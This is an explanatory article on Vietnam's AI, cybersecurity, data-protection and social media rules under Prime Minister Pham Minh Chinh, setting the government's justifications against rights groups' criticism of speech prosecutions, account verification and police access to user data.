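# Criticisms of Pham Minh Chinh's government's approach to AI and digital governance

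## The laws made under Chinh and the government's case for them

Pham Minh Chinh was prime minister of Vietnam from 5 April 2021 to 7 April 2026. During his term the government issued new rules on social media, personal data and cybersecurity, and the National Assembly, the country's legislature, passed the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence (AI) to take effect in Southeast Asia. Rights organisations say that these rules suppress speech and expose internet users to the police. Technology companies, their lobby groups and some lawyers complain that the government wrote the rules too fast and too loosely. *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents OpenAI and Microsoft among others, thought the consultation on the AI Law was rushed, and that the lawyers Thu Minh Le and Alex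 Do warned that the law's broad prohibitions give local authorities extensive enforcement powers.

The government replies that Vietnam needs protection from online fraud, deepfakes and dependence on foreign technology. It also says that a sound legal framework will help the country grow rich.

### Who makes the rules

The Communist Party, Vietnam's only legal party, sets the direction of policy in resolutions. Ministries turn those resolutions into drafts. The cabinet sends draft laws to the National Assembly, which debates and passes them. The government issues decrees without a vote in the Assembly, either to apply a law or to regulate a subject in detail.

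As prime minister, Chinh headed the cabinet, and he had sat in the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, since 2016. Late in his term he ranked third in the party, behind its general secretary, To Lam, and the state president, Luong Cuong. Earlier, he had spent most of the years from 1985 to 2011 in the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police and security services, and left it as a lieutenant general and deputy minister.

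Chinh did not sign any of the three main digital decrees of his term; deputy prime ministers did. Ho Duc Phoc signed Decree 147, on internet services, "for the Prime Minister", according to the translation in LuatVietnam's *Decree 147/2024/ND-CP management, provision and use of Internet services and cyberinformation* (2024). Vu Duc Dam signed Decree 53, on cybersecurity (LuatVietnam, *Decree 53/2022/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cyber Security*, 2022), and Tran Luu Quang signed Decree 13, on personal data (LuatVietnam, *Decree 13/2023/ND-CP personal data protection*, 2023). A deputy signs for the government, so the decrees are acts of Chinh's cabinet but weak evidence of what he personally thought.

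Chinh's role in the laws was less direct. His cabinet submitted the drafts of the AI Law and the 2025 Cybersecurity Law, and the Assembly's chairman, Tran Thanh Man, signed the laws. But 18 of the AI Law's 35 articles end with a clause that leaves details to the government, according to the translation on the government's news portal, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Article 13 also has the prime minister issue the list of high-risk AI systems, the most strictly regulated class. Whoever holds the office therefore decides much of what the AI Law means in practice.

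The Ministry of Public Security proposed Decree 53 and Decree 13 while To Lam, who became party leader in 2024, was its minister. It also drafted the 2025 Cybersecurity Law. According to the ministry's *National Assembly passes Law on Cybersecurity* (2025), To Lam's successor as minister, Luong Tam Quang, told deputies that the draft merged two older laws and was not meant to change the functions of ministries. VietNamNet's *Vietnam approves new cybersecurity law with strict digital ID verification* reports that the law gives the ministry "new and expansive responsibilities", including managing IP address identification. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the ministry had already taken over the lead on cybersecurity earlier in 2025.

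Nguyen Manh Hung proposed Decree 147 as minister of information and communications. In 2025 the Ministry of Science and Technology absorbed his ministry, and Hung, as science minister, later presented the AI Law.

The party ranks above the ministries. Article 4 of the 2025 Cybersecurity Law explicitly puts the protection of cybersecurity under the party's leadership, as LuatVietnam's *Law on Cybersecurity 2025, No. 116/2025/QH15* (2025) shows. VietnamPlus' *Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence hoped to create enough space for AI* reports that the AI bill likewise gave legal form to policies already in party and state resolutions. Viet Nam News' *AI positioned as a catalyst for global advancement* records that Quang cited one such party document, Resolution 57 on breakthroughs in science and technology, in a keynote on AI in September 2025. Le traces the run of technology laws since 2024 to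 To Lam's vision of an "era of national rise". "Chinh's government" is therefore an accurate name for the body that issued the decrees, but a less precise one for the source of the laws, because the party under To Lam set their direction and the police ministry did much of the drafting.

It is harder to judge how much the Assembly itself contributed. It passed the AI Law with 429 of 434 votes, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*, and the Cybersecurity Law with 434 of 443. These margins suggest that little was undecided by the time of the vote. But the AI bill had changed since Hung presented it on 17 November 2025. That draft had 36 articles and a separate class of "unacceptable-risk" systems, according to The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks*. The enacted law has 35 articles, no such class, and a list of prohibited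 acts.

### The main measures

Chinh inherited the first law in the table. The rest date from his term.

| Measure | Dates | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 Cybersecurity Law (Law 24/2018) | Passed 12 June 2018; lapsed 1 July 2026 | Security of information systems and unlawful content online |
| Decree 53/2022 | Issued 15 August 2022; in force 1 October 2022 | Applies the 2018 law, including its rules on data storage |
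| Decree 13/2023 | Issued 17 April 2023; in force 1 July 2023 | Consent to the use of personal data, and the rights of the people concerned |
| Decree 147/2024 | Issued 9 November 2024; in force 25 December 2024 | Internet services, social media, online games and domain names |
| Data Law (Law 60/2024) | 2024 | Management and sharing of digital data |
| Digital Technology Industry Law (Law 71/2025) | Passed 14 June 2025 | Growth of the technology industry, with a chapter on AI |
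| Personal Data Protection Law | Passed June 2025; in force January 2026 | Personal data, now under a law as well as a decree |
| 2025 Cybersecurity Law (Law 116/2025) | Passed 10 December 2025; in force 1 July 2026 | Replaces the 2018 law and a 2015 law on information security |
| AI Law (Law 134/2025) | Passed 10 December 2025; in force 1 March 2026 | Duties that rise with the risk of an AI system, and support for domestic AI |

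Less than six months after passing the Digital Technology Industry Law, the Assembly voted to repeal its AI chapter through Article 33 of the AI Law. The official explanation, given in World and Vietnam Report's *Proactively shaping the rules in the digital era*, is that the chapter was only an initial framework and did not comprehensively regulate AI development and use.

These laws define "cybersecurity" more broadly than an English reader might expect. The term covers defending computers and networks against intrusion, but Article 2 of the 2025 law also includes ensuring that online information does not harm national security, social order or the lawful interests of others. Under that definition, a false or hostile post can itself be a security problem, which is why the same law deals with both malware and "propaganda against the State". The law also defines a "national cyberspace", the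 part of the online world under Vietnam's sovereignty, jurisdiction and control.

The AI Law uses more familiar terms. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A provider puts the system on the market or into use under its own name, and a deployer uses it in professional or commercial work.

### The government's case

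Chinh made the case for fighting cybercrime on 25 October 2025, when countries gathered in Hanoi to sign the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime. According to World and Vietnam Report's *Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh emphasizes cybersecurity as 'backbone' of national digital*, he put the damage from cybercrime at 3–5% of global GDP. He added that fighting it would protect social trust and help "maintain political stability, national independence, sovereignty" and the safety of every citizen. The damage figure is global and does not measure losses in Vietnam. Chinh treated protecting citizens from fraud and keeping the political order stable as parts of one task, as the law does in its definition of cybersecurity. A critic can accept the need to fight fraud but object to including political stability in the same task.

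Hung's ministry made a more specific case about AI in a document he took to the Assembly's standing committee in November 2025. According to The Hanoi Times's summary, the ministry warned that deepfakes can be used for fraud, defamation and disinformation and can destabilise society, and that the law changes more slowly than the technology. The government can cite Decree 13 as a response to the theft and sale of personal data. The decree bans trade in personal data unless another law allows it, and lists 11 rights, including the rights to withdraw consent and to have data deleted. Many of these rights have the same exception for other laws, so their value depends on what those laws permit.

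Much of this activity crosses borders, which makes it hard for Vietnamese investigators to follow. "No nation can be safe if others are not safe in cyberspace," Chinh told reporters after the signing, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Signing of Hanoi Convention shows global trust in Vietnam* (2025). In his speech to the conference, he called for a partnership of states, international organisations and large technology companies, and for better-trained investigators, according to Viet Nam News' *PM calls for efforts to turn Hanoi Convention into inspiration for global* (2025). The government has also set its own rules for foreign organisations. Decree 147 applies to those that provide information to users in Vietnam from abroad, and the AI Law requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to keep a legal point of contact in the country.

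The fullest statement of the government's thinking on AI is *Minister of Science and Technology Nguyen Manh Hung speaks about AI* (Nguyen, 2025), which Hung published on 5 December 2025, five days before the vote. Hung compares AI to electricity and telecommunications because he sees it as infrastructure, and he argues that a country that masters it gains an advantage in everything from healthcare to defence. He lists six principles behind the AI Law: management by risk, transparency and accountability, people at the centre, self-reliance through domestic AI, AI as a motor of growth, and digital sovereignty. He defines digital sovereignty as national control over data, infrastructure and AI technology. "The technology is global, but the data is local," he writes, and he concludes that important specialised applications must run on Vietnamese infrastructure. Article 16 of the AI Law accordingly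 requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure if they are on a list that the prime minister issues.

Hung does not want to shut out foreign technology. He commits Vietnam to open standards and open-source software, and describes a path that is both global and local and combines cooperation with self-reliance. He does not explain in his article how this would work for a foreign company whose product is on the prime minister's list.

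The government's case for sovereignty rests on economic growth. To Lam wants Vietnam to be a developed, high-income country by 2045. Hung argues that war made the country miss earlier industrial revolutions and that AI is its chance to catch up and, among other gains, achieve double-digit growth. The police ministry makes the same argument. SGGP's *Minister stresses AI's breakthrough role in overcoming middle-income trap* reports that Quang called AI critical to escaping that trap, in which a country outgrows cheap labour but never becomes rich.

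Along with the rules, the government offers domestic firms money and customers. Nguyen Manh Hung calls the domestic market "the cradle for creating Vietnamese AI enterprises" and promises at least 30–40% of his ministry's Technology Innovation Fund for AI applications, including vouchers that small businesses can use to pay for Vietnamese AI. The AI Law adds a national AI development fund, priority for AI products in public purchasing, and help for start-ups and small firms with the cost of proving that they comply. The 2025 Cybersecurity Law requires state bodies to give priority to domestic security products and to spend at least 15% of their budgets for digital projects on security.

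The government's last argument is that people must keep control of AI. Thanh Hà's *Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh* records Chinh saying at a discussion in Malaysia on 28 May 2025 that there was no need to fear AI and that governments should encourage it, provided it stayed safe and controllable. "People invented AI, not AI invented humans," he said, so people could not let it replace them all or take all their jobs and creativity. In January 2026, a month after the AI Law passed, he ordered three ministries to report on AI's effects on different sectors and industries, according to VGP's *Prime Minister calls for evaluating AI impacts on sectors, industries*. When the law came into force, Hung told the National Assembly, "We can't let AI freely develop outside of a legal framework," according to Le.

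The enacted text supports much of this. Article 4 requires that humans be able to oversee and intervene in the decisions of AI systems, and Article 27 keeps officials responsible for decisions they make with AI's help. Agencies that operate high-risk systems must also write and publish an impact assessment, excluding secrets and personal data. But Article 1 exempts AI activities that serve only national defence, security or cipher work, so the principle of human control does not cover some of the systems where citizens might want it most.

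Official descriptions of the AI Law can also overstate what it provides. World and Vietnam Report says it gives people affected by an automated system the right to know, to receive an explanation and to appeal. The law requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to give affected people public information, in general terms, about how the systems work, and it provides for compensation. But none of its articles gives a person the right to appeal against an automated decision. The World and Vietnam Report piece also acknowledges that people will need specific guidance on how to complain and obtain redress.

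### The handover

Chinh left office before he could apply most of what his government had prepared. On 7 April 2026, a new National Assembly unanimously elected Le Minh Hung, a former governor of the central bank and head of the party's personnel commission, as prime minister until 2031 (Le, 2026, *Mr. Le Minh Hung unanimously elected as new Prime Minister of Vietnam*). The AI Law had been in force for five weeks. Two weeks before the handover, the government had still not released the final rules on risk classification and labelling, according to Le's article on the AI Law. AI systems already in use before 1 March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. The 2025 Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 July 2026, twelve weeks after Chinh left.

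## Rights organisations on online speech and anonymity

Patricia Gossman, associate Asia director at Human Rights Watch, says the Vietnamese police treat any criticism of the Communist Party as a national security matter (2024). If she is right, every power that helps the police trace fraudsters also helps them trace critics. Rights organisations base much of their case against Decree 147 and the 2025 Cybersecurity Law on this point. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2025), written to help decide asylum claims, similarly reports that the constitution guarantees free speech but that in practice the party does not tolerate public criticism of its human rights record.

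### One critical post

Under Decree 147, people in Vietnam can post, comment or livestream on social media only from accounts they have verified with a phone number or national ID number. The rule covers foreign platforms, such as Facebook, that store data in Vietnam or receive more than 100,000 visits a month from users there. These platforms must give users' details to the authorities on request. Dissidents have tended to post anonymously, so Human Rights Watch expects account verification to expose them to arrest.

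Under Decree 147, a ministry can order Facebook to remove a video within 24 hours. If an ordinary user complains, Facebook has 48 hours. In *An analysis of Decree 147 on social media*, written for the rights group The 88 Project, Altman-Lupu and Swanton (2025) warn that complaints could become a tool of the party's online brigades, networks of state employees and volunteers who spread the official line and harass dissidents. They add that foreign platforms may ignore such complaints.

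Since 1 July 2026, the 2025 Cybersecurity Law has given platforms 24 hours to comply with official requests, or six in urgent cases. Kian Vesteinsson of Freedom House, a Washington non-profit that scores countries on internet freedom, told Alam (2026), in *Vietnam Tightens Online Speech Controls as Cyber Law Takes Effect*, that staff cannot judge that quickly whether a post breaks local law. He expects platforms to remove too much because they risk heavy fines or a block. According to *Vietnam strengthens protection of human civil rights in cyberspace*, published by the state news agency's VietnamPlus, the six-hour limit applies only to urgent cases involving national security. That restriction would be a real safeguard if the police read "national security" narrowly, but Gossman denies that they do.

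Under Decree 147, the authorities can have an account suspended if it frequently carries content they consider illegal, and the platform must close it permanently after three suspensions. This rule probably matters more than the decree's removal deadlines. Altman-Lupu and Swanton estimate that foreign platforms already complied with about nine in ten orders to restrict political speech, but the ministry complained in its papers that they refused to ban the accounts behind the posts. The decree makes that refusal a breach, which the authorities can punish with fines or by blocking the service. In February 2025, people at the technology companies told The 88 Project that they were still working out how to comply.

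According to Alam, the woman herself may face a fine of up to 50 million dong (about $1,900) or a criminal charge. Article 331 of the penal code punishes people who "abuse" freedoms such as speech and religion to infringe the interests of the state, organisations or individuals. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or seven if the offence has "a negative impact on social security, order and safety". Human Rights Watch's *We'll All Be Arrested Soon* (2025) compares this text with an older version, which reserved the longer sentences for "serious circumstances". Article 117, on propaganda against the state, carries up to 20 years in prison.

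In June 2024 Hanoi police questioned Doan Bao Chau, a journalist who had worked extensively with the New York Times, for nearly ten hours about interviews he had posted on Facebook with lawyers, activists and relatives of political prisoners. He told Altman-Lupu and Swanton that police accused him of breaching the Cybersecurity Law by spreading misinformation in five videos. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights* reports that police charged him under Article 117 in August 2025 over six videos and interviews he had given to international media. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Vietnamese journalist Doan Bao Chau sentenced in absentia to 7 years* (2026) records that a Hanoi court sentenced him in absentia on 3 August 2026, four months after Chinh left office. He published under his own name, and police first acted against him six months before Decree 147 took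 effect, so they did not need the decree to find or charge him.

Account verification would probably affect little-known users more than well-known ones. In June 2024 police in Phu Tho province went through the profiles of all 13,328 members of a Facebook group named after an exiled dissident lawyer, Nguyen Van Dai. They found 20 who lived in the province, went to their homes and told them to leave the group. Altman-Lupu and Swanton think verified accounts would make such a search much quicker.

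### The ban on citizen journalism

Decree 147 is also meant to stop people from reporting the news. Altman-Lupu and Swanton read it as banning users from publishing "reports, investigations, [and] press interviews" on social media and requiring platforms to prevent them from doing so. It is less certain how far the platforms' duty binds foreign companies. They cite Article 35 for it, while foreign platforms' other duties come from Article 23, and Human Rights Watch's list of Article 23 duties does not include it.

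Article 36 also bars pages and groups from using names that people could mistake for a press agency's. The forbidden words include "news", "information" and "media". Part of this is reasonable, since a fake newspaper page can easily deceive people, but the list would also forbid a neighbourhood page from calling itself "Traffic News". Citizen reporters cannot easily become lawful journalists, because journalists in Vietnam need state accreditation.

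Altman-Lupu and Swanton found the drafters' reasons on government websites, in documents that the Ministry of Information and Communications wrote between 2020 and 2023. In 2020 the ministry complained that news was no longer the exclusive business of the press, and that ordinary citizens were publishing reports, interviews and livestreams critical of the government, a trend the researchers translate as the "newspaperization" of social media. The ministry also wrote that slow removals by Facebook, YouTube and TikTok let "hostile forces and dissidents" spread propaganda and incite protests. It argued that verification would help the authorities detect violations more effectively and prevent people from using anonymous accounts to commit fraud.

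The researchers are critics of the government, and they chose and translated these passages. They can also overstate their case. They describe four years of drafting "behind closed doors", but according to their own notes, 106 agencies and enterprises, including eight foreign organisations, sent comments to the ministry. Still, the documents are the ministry's own, and they list criticism of the government as a problem for the decree to solve, so suppressing criticism was one of the decree's purposes from the start, along with combating fraud.

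### Deepfakes and the AI Law

Rules on AI-generated content are harder for critics to oppose, because deepfake fraud is real and few people would defend it. Article 7 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) forbids using AI to simulate real people or events in order to deceive, but only where the deception is intentional, systematic and seriously harmful. A fraudster who clones a voice to empty bank accounts fits this description. Another clause of the article forbids using AI to make or spread falsified content that could seriously damage national security or social order and safety. It does not mention intent to deceive or actual harm, so it gives much less protection to a satirist who makes a deepfake of the party leader singing.

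Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology's *Law on Artificial Intelligence establishes a mechanism to control high-tech fraud* presents Article 7 as a legal basis for dealing with voice scams and fake videos, and describes the ban on AI impersonation as absolute. The article's clause on deception is narrower than an absolute ban, while its clause on falsified content covers much more than fraud. Article 11 lets creative works carry their AI label in a way that does not spoil them, but Article 7 has no exception for satire. The 2025 Cybersecurity Law also bans using AI to imitate other people's images or voices "contrary to the provisions of law", in the translation from LuatVietnam's *Law on Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), so which imitations are illegal depends on other laws.

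On 31 December 2025, before either law took effect, a Hanoi court sentenced Le Trung Khoa, a journalist living in Germany, to 17 years in prison in absentia under Article 117. Nguyen Ngoc Nhu Quynh, a blogger and former political prisoner, wrote in Asia Times that the indictment accused Khoa of using AI and deepfakes to forge the voices and images of party and state leaders. She calls his work political satire. *Nguyễn Văn Đài, Lê Trung Khoa sentenced to 17 years' imprisonment* (Viet Nam News, 2025) summarises the indictment without mentioning deepfakes. It refers to 21 videos and ten articles that allegedly distorted facts, caused public anxiety and smeared leaders. The deepfake claim therefore rests on an opinion piece by a committed opponent of the government, but it is specific enough to check against the indictment.

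The sentences given to Khoa's co-defendants are hard to explain as a response to anything he did with AI. Pham Quang Thien got five years and six months for writing one article, and Do Van Nga got seven years for writing nine.

### Counting prosecutions

By Human Rights Watch's count, courts sentenced at least 124 people to prison under Article 331 between 2018 and February 2025, compared with 28 under its predecessor from 2011 to 2017. The organisation calls the earlier period six years, but 2011 to 2017 inclusive is seven, so the average rose from four a year to about 17. Its researchers used court documents, state and independent media, and hundreds of posts and videos. Such counts miss unreported trials, and part of the rise may come from better reporting of obscure cases. I doubt that this explains a fourfold increase, but it can't be ruled out from these figures.

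Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) counts at least 32 prison sentences under Article 331 in 2025. This figure cannot simply be added to the 124, because both counts include January and February 2025. The lawyer Tran Dinh Trien, for example, was sentenced to three years in January 2025 for criticising the then chief justice on social media. Trien was a senior party member, which fits the organisation's argument that prosecutions under the article now extend well beyond known dissidents.

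Some of these people are in prison for reasons other than online speech. Courts have also used Article 331 against an activist who joined unapproved religious groups and a seamstress who let her partner use her laptop to talk about politics.

Arrest figures vary with what each organisation counts. The 88 Project found 56 political arrests in 2025, twice as many as in 2022 and the third yearly rise in a row, according to *A rights group warns Vietnam is ramping up arrests under broad laws* (Rising, 2026). The group counts only people it could name and whose cases it could follow, so its co-director Ben Swanton believes the true number is much higher. Its count also includes a man who helped villagers demand fair compensation for land taken for a highway. Amnesty International counts at least 43 people arrested and prosecuted for expression under four articles of the penal code, Human Rights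 Watch counts at least 40 arrested for criticising the government, and the exile-run group Defend the Defenders (2026) counts 34 activists. Even the lowest count is higher than the roughly 28 arrests implied by The 88 Project's comparison with 2022, although the definitions differ.

It is less clear how much of this Chinh is responsible for. Swanton blames the rise of To Lam. Altman-Lupu and Swanton report that online activity already accounted for more than 80% of political arrests in 2022, up from 48% in 2019, so the trend had begun before Chinh's cabinet gave the police new tools.

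### Fines and warnings

Most people punished for a post never go to court. Amnesty International reports that in Chinh's last full year in office, police used Decree 14 of 2022 to fine people 5–10 million dong ($190–380) for criticising policies or the police. In November 2025, police dealt with at least 52 cases in Dak Lak province alone over posts about floods, landslides and the relief effort. Some of these cases may have been justified, since false rumours can lead to deaths in a flood, but the total does not separate rumours from comments on how well the government was handling relief.

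Under Chinh's successor, the police have pursued people who merely react to banned material. In Son La province, they called in more than 50 people who had commented on or shared content linked to Khoa, warned 46 and fined four. Police in Ha Tinh warned 135 people, and police in Da Nang questioned 79. These figures come from a state press report, Viet Nam News' *Vietnamese police continue crackdown on anti-state social media activity* (2026), which gives Khoa's sentence as 15 years, not 17.

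Alam found that people had been fined for a ghost story, for a meme about a biofuel that the government had made compulsory, and for insulting the police. In June 2026, one person was fined 7.5 million dong for pictures of rice grains popping into popcorn in Hanoi's heatwave. The 2025 Cybersecurity Law had not yet taken effect, so it was not the basis for that fine. The new law adds offences, including calling for boycotts that harm businesses and causing division among the people. The administrator of a pro-Palestinian Facebook page told Alam that a boycott movement "will never happen in Vietnam" under the new law.

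Lana Z., who leads a team at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and withheld her surname for safety, told Alam that fines are cheaper and easier to scale than prosecutions. Police publish many of the fines on Facebook with the offender's initials and a blurred photograph. She argues that this shows everyone else the police are watching.

### A score that did not move

Freedom House scored Vietnam 22 out of 100 in *Freedom on the Net 2021* and in each of the next four editions. The score was 24 in 2016, before the first Cybersecurity Law. A defender of Chinh's government could argue that internet freedom did not get worse under him.

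Vietnam's unchanged score is a weak defence of the government because many of its marks could not fall any further. In the 2025 edition, Freedom House gave Vietnam zero on nine of 21 questions, including those on forced removal of content, criminal penalties for online activity and the punishment of individual users. It linked Decree 147 to three questions. Two were already at zero, and the third, on anonymity and encryption, could have fallen from one out of four but did not. The unchanged score is compatible with a worsening that the other evidence supports, but does not itself show one.

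Freedom House seems to have no internet freedom rating for Vietnam for 2026. Vesteinsson (2026) explains in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* that the organisation paused its coverage of 34 countries and assessed 38, and its *Vietnam* page lists internet reports only up to 2025. Even if it had included Vietnam, the new edition would have missed the first weeks of the 2025 Cybersecurity Law because it covers the year to May 2026.

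### Crime or criticism

The Vietnamese government has always denied holding prisoners of conscience and says it imprisons only people who break the law, according to Defend the Defenders (2025). Human Rights Watch reports that at a United Nations review in July 2025, the government's delegation dismissed virtually all the concerns that experts raised about free expression and other rights. The foreign ministry did not answer questions from Rising of the Associated Press about The 88 Project's findings. The government's claim that it imprisons only lawbreakers does little to answer its critics, who agree that these people broke Articles 117 and 331 as Vietnamese courts read them but object that the articles make criticism a crime.

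The police ministry's better argument is that the threats are real. Lana Z. accepts that cybercrime and fraud are legitimate concerns. State media add that much of the hostile material comes from abroad. SGGP's *Vietnam confronts wave of AI-driven disinformation against government* cites a police estimate that foreign-based operators ran over 60% of the channels spreading disinformation in 2023. That estimate depends on what the police call disinformation, and they apply the word to a lot of what Khoa publishes.

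The government can also cite similar rules in other countries. India gave platforms three hours to remove flagged content in February 2026, half of Vietnam's shortest limit, and Australia requires platforms to check users' ages. But Australia's checks establish whether a user is under 16, and its law requires companies to collect as little data as they can. Vietnam's rule is closer to that of China, which has required real names online since at least 2012, and to a Turkish bill that would tie every social media account to a state digital identity. Vesteinsson criticises the Indian, Chinese and Turkish measures for the same reasons that rights organisations criticise Vietnam's.

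One way to test the two sides is to ask which of the rules a fraud investigator would need. Verification would help, at least against clumsy fraudsters, and so would fast removal, but it is hard to see how a ban on interviews would. Officials cited both crime on the app and antigovernment content from opposition groups as reasons for blocking Telegram in May 2025. (Freedom House attributes the order to the Ministry of Information and Communications, but that ministry became part of the Ministry of Science and Technology in 2025, so the order probably came from the merged body.) The party has also put the police in charge of tracing deepfakes and the sources of fake news. According to Vương's *Develop deepfake tracking capabilities, trace fake news lines*, it did so in a plan to carry out its strategy for "ideological work".

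The rules are therefore aimed at both crime and criticism, and the ministry's own papers make it implausible that critics are caught only by accident. How much fraud the rules prevent is unclear, because the ministry made its case for verification before anyone had tried it under Decree 147, and the rights organisations record prisoners and fines but don't count scams.

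## Data storage, surveillance and police access

Account verification lets platforms identify their users, and the police can then request this information. Article 25 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Cybersecurity* (2025) gives online companies 24 hours to hand over a user's information after a police request, or three hours if national security or someone's life is in danger. The police may ask in writing, by email or by telephone. The 2018 law required a written request and set no deadline, so the law that Chinh's cabinet submitted made police access easier and faster.

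Chinh's successors wrote the detailed rules. A deputy prime minister signed the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cybersecurity* (2026) on 19 August 2026, seven weeks after the law took effect. The new decree replaced Decree 53. It keeps the deadlines and adds a requirement that requests come in a form that lets the company confirm who is making them.

### Who must keep what

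| Who | What they must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic online companies | Users' personal information and account data, in Vietnam | At least 24 months |
| Foreign online companies | The same, but only if the minister of public security orders it | At least 24 months |
| Domestic and foreign online companies | Logs of accounts, login and logout times, and IP addresses | At least 12 months |
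| Telecom and internet access companies | Records that link each IP address to a subscriber | At least 12 months |

The account data consist of account names, times of use, credit card details, email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses of the latest login and logout. They do not include the contents of private messages. Decree 53 also covered data on the friends and groups a user interacted with. Decree 333 drops this category, which is a gain for privacy, but Article 25 of the law still mentions data on users' relationships, so the government could restore it by decree.

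The law is stricter on data localization than Decree 333. Article 25 of the law unconditionally requires foreign companies to store data in Vietnam and open a branch or office there. Under Decree 333, the minister can order this only after the police have asked a company three times within six months to help deal with illegal activity on its service, and it has failed to comply fully. Decree 53 set no minimum number of requests. Under Decree 333, a company has 12 months to comply with the minister's order.

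Companies may choose how to store the data, provided they can retrieve it promptly for the authorities. The decree's storage articles do not prohibit companies from keeping another copy abroad.

### Two objections to data localization

Foreign companies and the US Trade Representative object to data localization as a cost and a barrier to trade. A company that serves several countries from one data centre has to pay for extra storage and an office in Vietnam. Decree 333 greatly weakens this complaint for foreign companies that cooperate with the police, because it doesn't require them to have either. Domestic companies have no such exception. Decree 53 counted any company registered and headquartered in Vietnam as domestic, including a foreign group's local subsidiary, but Decree 333 does not define the term.

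Rights organisations worry more about who can access data without a court order than about where it is stored. In their view, the three-request rule makes the problem worse because it turns local storage into a penalty for refusing police requests. A company that meets only part of a request is treated as having failed to comply. Companies that want to avoid the expense of local storage therefore have a reason to hand over the data of users they might otherwise have protected.

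The police ministry argues that data localization is needed because its investigators cannot reach data held abroad. They have no power to search a server in Singapore, and a foreign company can ignore their requests. Investigators could instead ask other governments for help, which the convention signed in Hanoi in 2025 is meant to make easier. This is slower, and the other government can refuse a request it considers political.

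The government also has evidence that Vietnamese people's data need protection. It counted about 552,000 cyberattacks in 2025 and some 300 illegal offers of personal data, according to Đại Đoàn Kết's *Luật An ninh dữ liệu* (2026). The newspaper says those offers covered more than 1.7 million records in total, but it includes among them the theft of over 160 million customer records from a single credit institution. Both figures cannot be right unless they count different things. Local storage helps the police reach data but does not prevent theft. The largest theft hit an institution that probably already kept its data in Vietnam.

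### The person behind an IP address

An IP address identifies an internet connection, and internet companies often give many customers the same public address at once. An officer who finds an address in a fraudster's login record may have hundreds of possible suspects. The 2025 Cybersecurity Law makes internet companies responsible for working out which customer was using the address. They must be able to give the police the subscriber's name, national ID number, and registered address or phone number within 24 hours, or three hours in urgent cases. Diễn đàn Doanh nghiệp (2025) described IP identification in the draft law as a tool for investigations, and it would clearly help in a case of bank fraud.

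Article 22 of Decree 333 requires companies to record more than they seem to need to tell apart customers who share an IP address. To do that, a company has to record the time and the port, a number attached to each connection. The decree also makes it record the address of the server that the customer contacted in each connection. If a small website has its own server, that address can reveal which site the customer visited, though not what they read.

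Recording destinations has a legitimate use when a website has logged only a shared IP address and no port, because the destination can help identify the customer. But Article 16 of the same decree requires online services to record ports when users log in and out, so a service that complies should already have what the police need. The combined effect is a log, at least a year long, of the servers each subscriber contacted. Internet companies must be able to supply it to the police in real time.

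Article 41 of the law also requires companies to set up technical connections to the police and transmit data over them on request. Article 23 of the decree requires police to make a specific request each time, so the connections do not prove that officers can browse the records freely.

### Who approves a request

The police do not need a judge's approval to use cybersecurity measures or collect electronic data. Article 4 of Decree 333 allows them to use a cybersecurity measure only for a proper purpose and with written approval from a "competent person". Article 12 lets the ministry's own cybersecurity force, which will use the data, decide whether to collect it. The force may invite an independent third party to witness the collection, but the witness has no say in whether it goes ahead.

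The police can demand user information without suspecting a crime. Article 5 of the law lists data collection separately from criminal proceedings, and Article 25 lets the police demand user information to verify or deal with any violation of cybersecurity law, including insulting leaders and posting false information that causes public panic. VietNamNet cited illegal data markets with thousands of members and a rise in anti-government propaganda as reasons for the 2025 law. The same procedure therefore applies to selling stolen bank details and to posting a rude remark about a minister.

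The law and its decree contain some limits that could restrain a careless officer, but they do little to restrain the ministry. The law forbids officials to abuse cybersecurity measures, and the decree provides compensation if such abuse harms someone's rights. If the ministry orders a computer system to shut down in an emergency, it must confirm the order in writing within 24 hours, or the operator may switch the system back on. The decree sets no similar consequence for a faulty request for data. It also does not require the police to tell users when they obtain their data, so few users would know they had anything to complain about. Under Article 39 of the law, the ministry itself handles complaints.

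### The United Nations review

Five months before the Assembly passed the law, the UN Human Rights Committee's *Concluding observations on the fourth periodic report of Viet Nam* (2025) called for judicial review of surveillance, independent oversight and, where possible, notice to people whose communications the authorities had intercepted. The Committee, a group of independent experts, monitors how states observe the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It criticised Decree 147 for requiring account verification and for its vague criteria for illegal content, and told Vietnam to amend or abolish that decree, Decree 53 and the Law on Cybersecurity.

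The committee expressed concern about "allegations" of unlawful surveillance, internet blackouts and cut telephone lines, particularly against activists, journalists and minorities, but did not find any individual case proven.

The UN Human Rights Committee questioned a Vietnamese delegation, led by the deputy justice minister, on 7 and 8 July 2025. One expert asked whether the government would consider repealing or better justifying the rule that social media users, including those outside Vietnam, must register with their real names and phone numbers. According to UN Geneva's *In Dialogue with Viet Nam, Experts of the Human Rights Committee Commend*, a press summary and not an official record, the delegation replied that registration protected everyone's legitimate rights and helped keep the internet healthy. It added that the cybersecurity law set precise conditions for restricting internet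 access and affected only people who broke the law.

Another expert asked about targeted surveillance of activists and journalists. According to UN Geneva's summary, the delegation answered in general terms, acknowledging the need for "a better mechanism to ensure confidentiality and privacy" and pointing to the new Personal Data Protection Law, which it said guaranteed a right to complain.

Like Decree 13, that law normally requires consent to use personal data. But it makes exceptions when the data are used for the work of state agencies, to fight crime or to protect against threats to national security. The committee had objected to Article 17 of the decree because it let the authorities take data without notice or consent. The new law therefore protects people much better against businesses that sell their data than against police who request it from those businesses.

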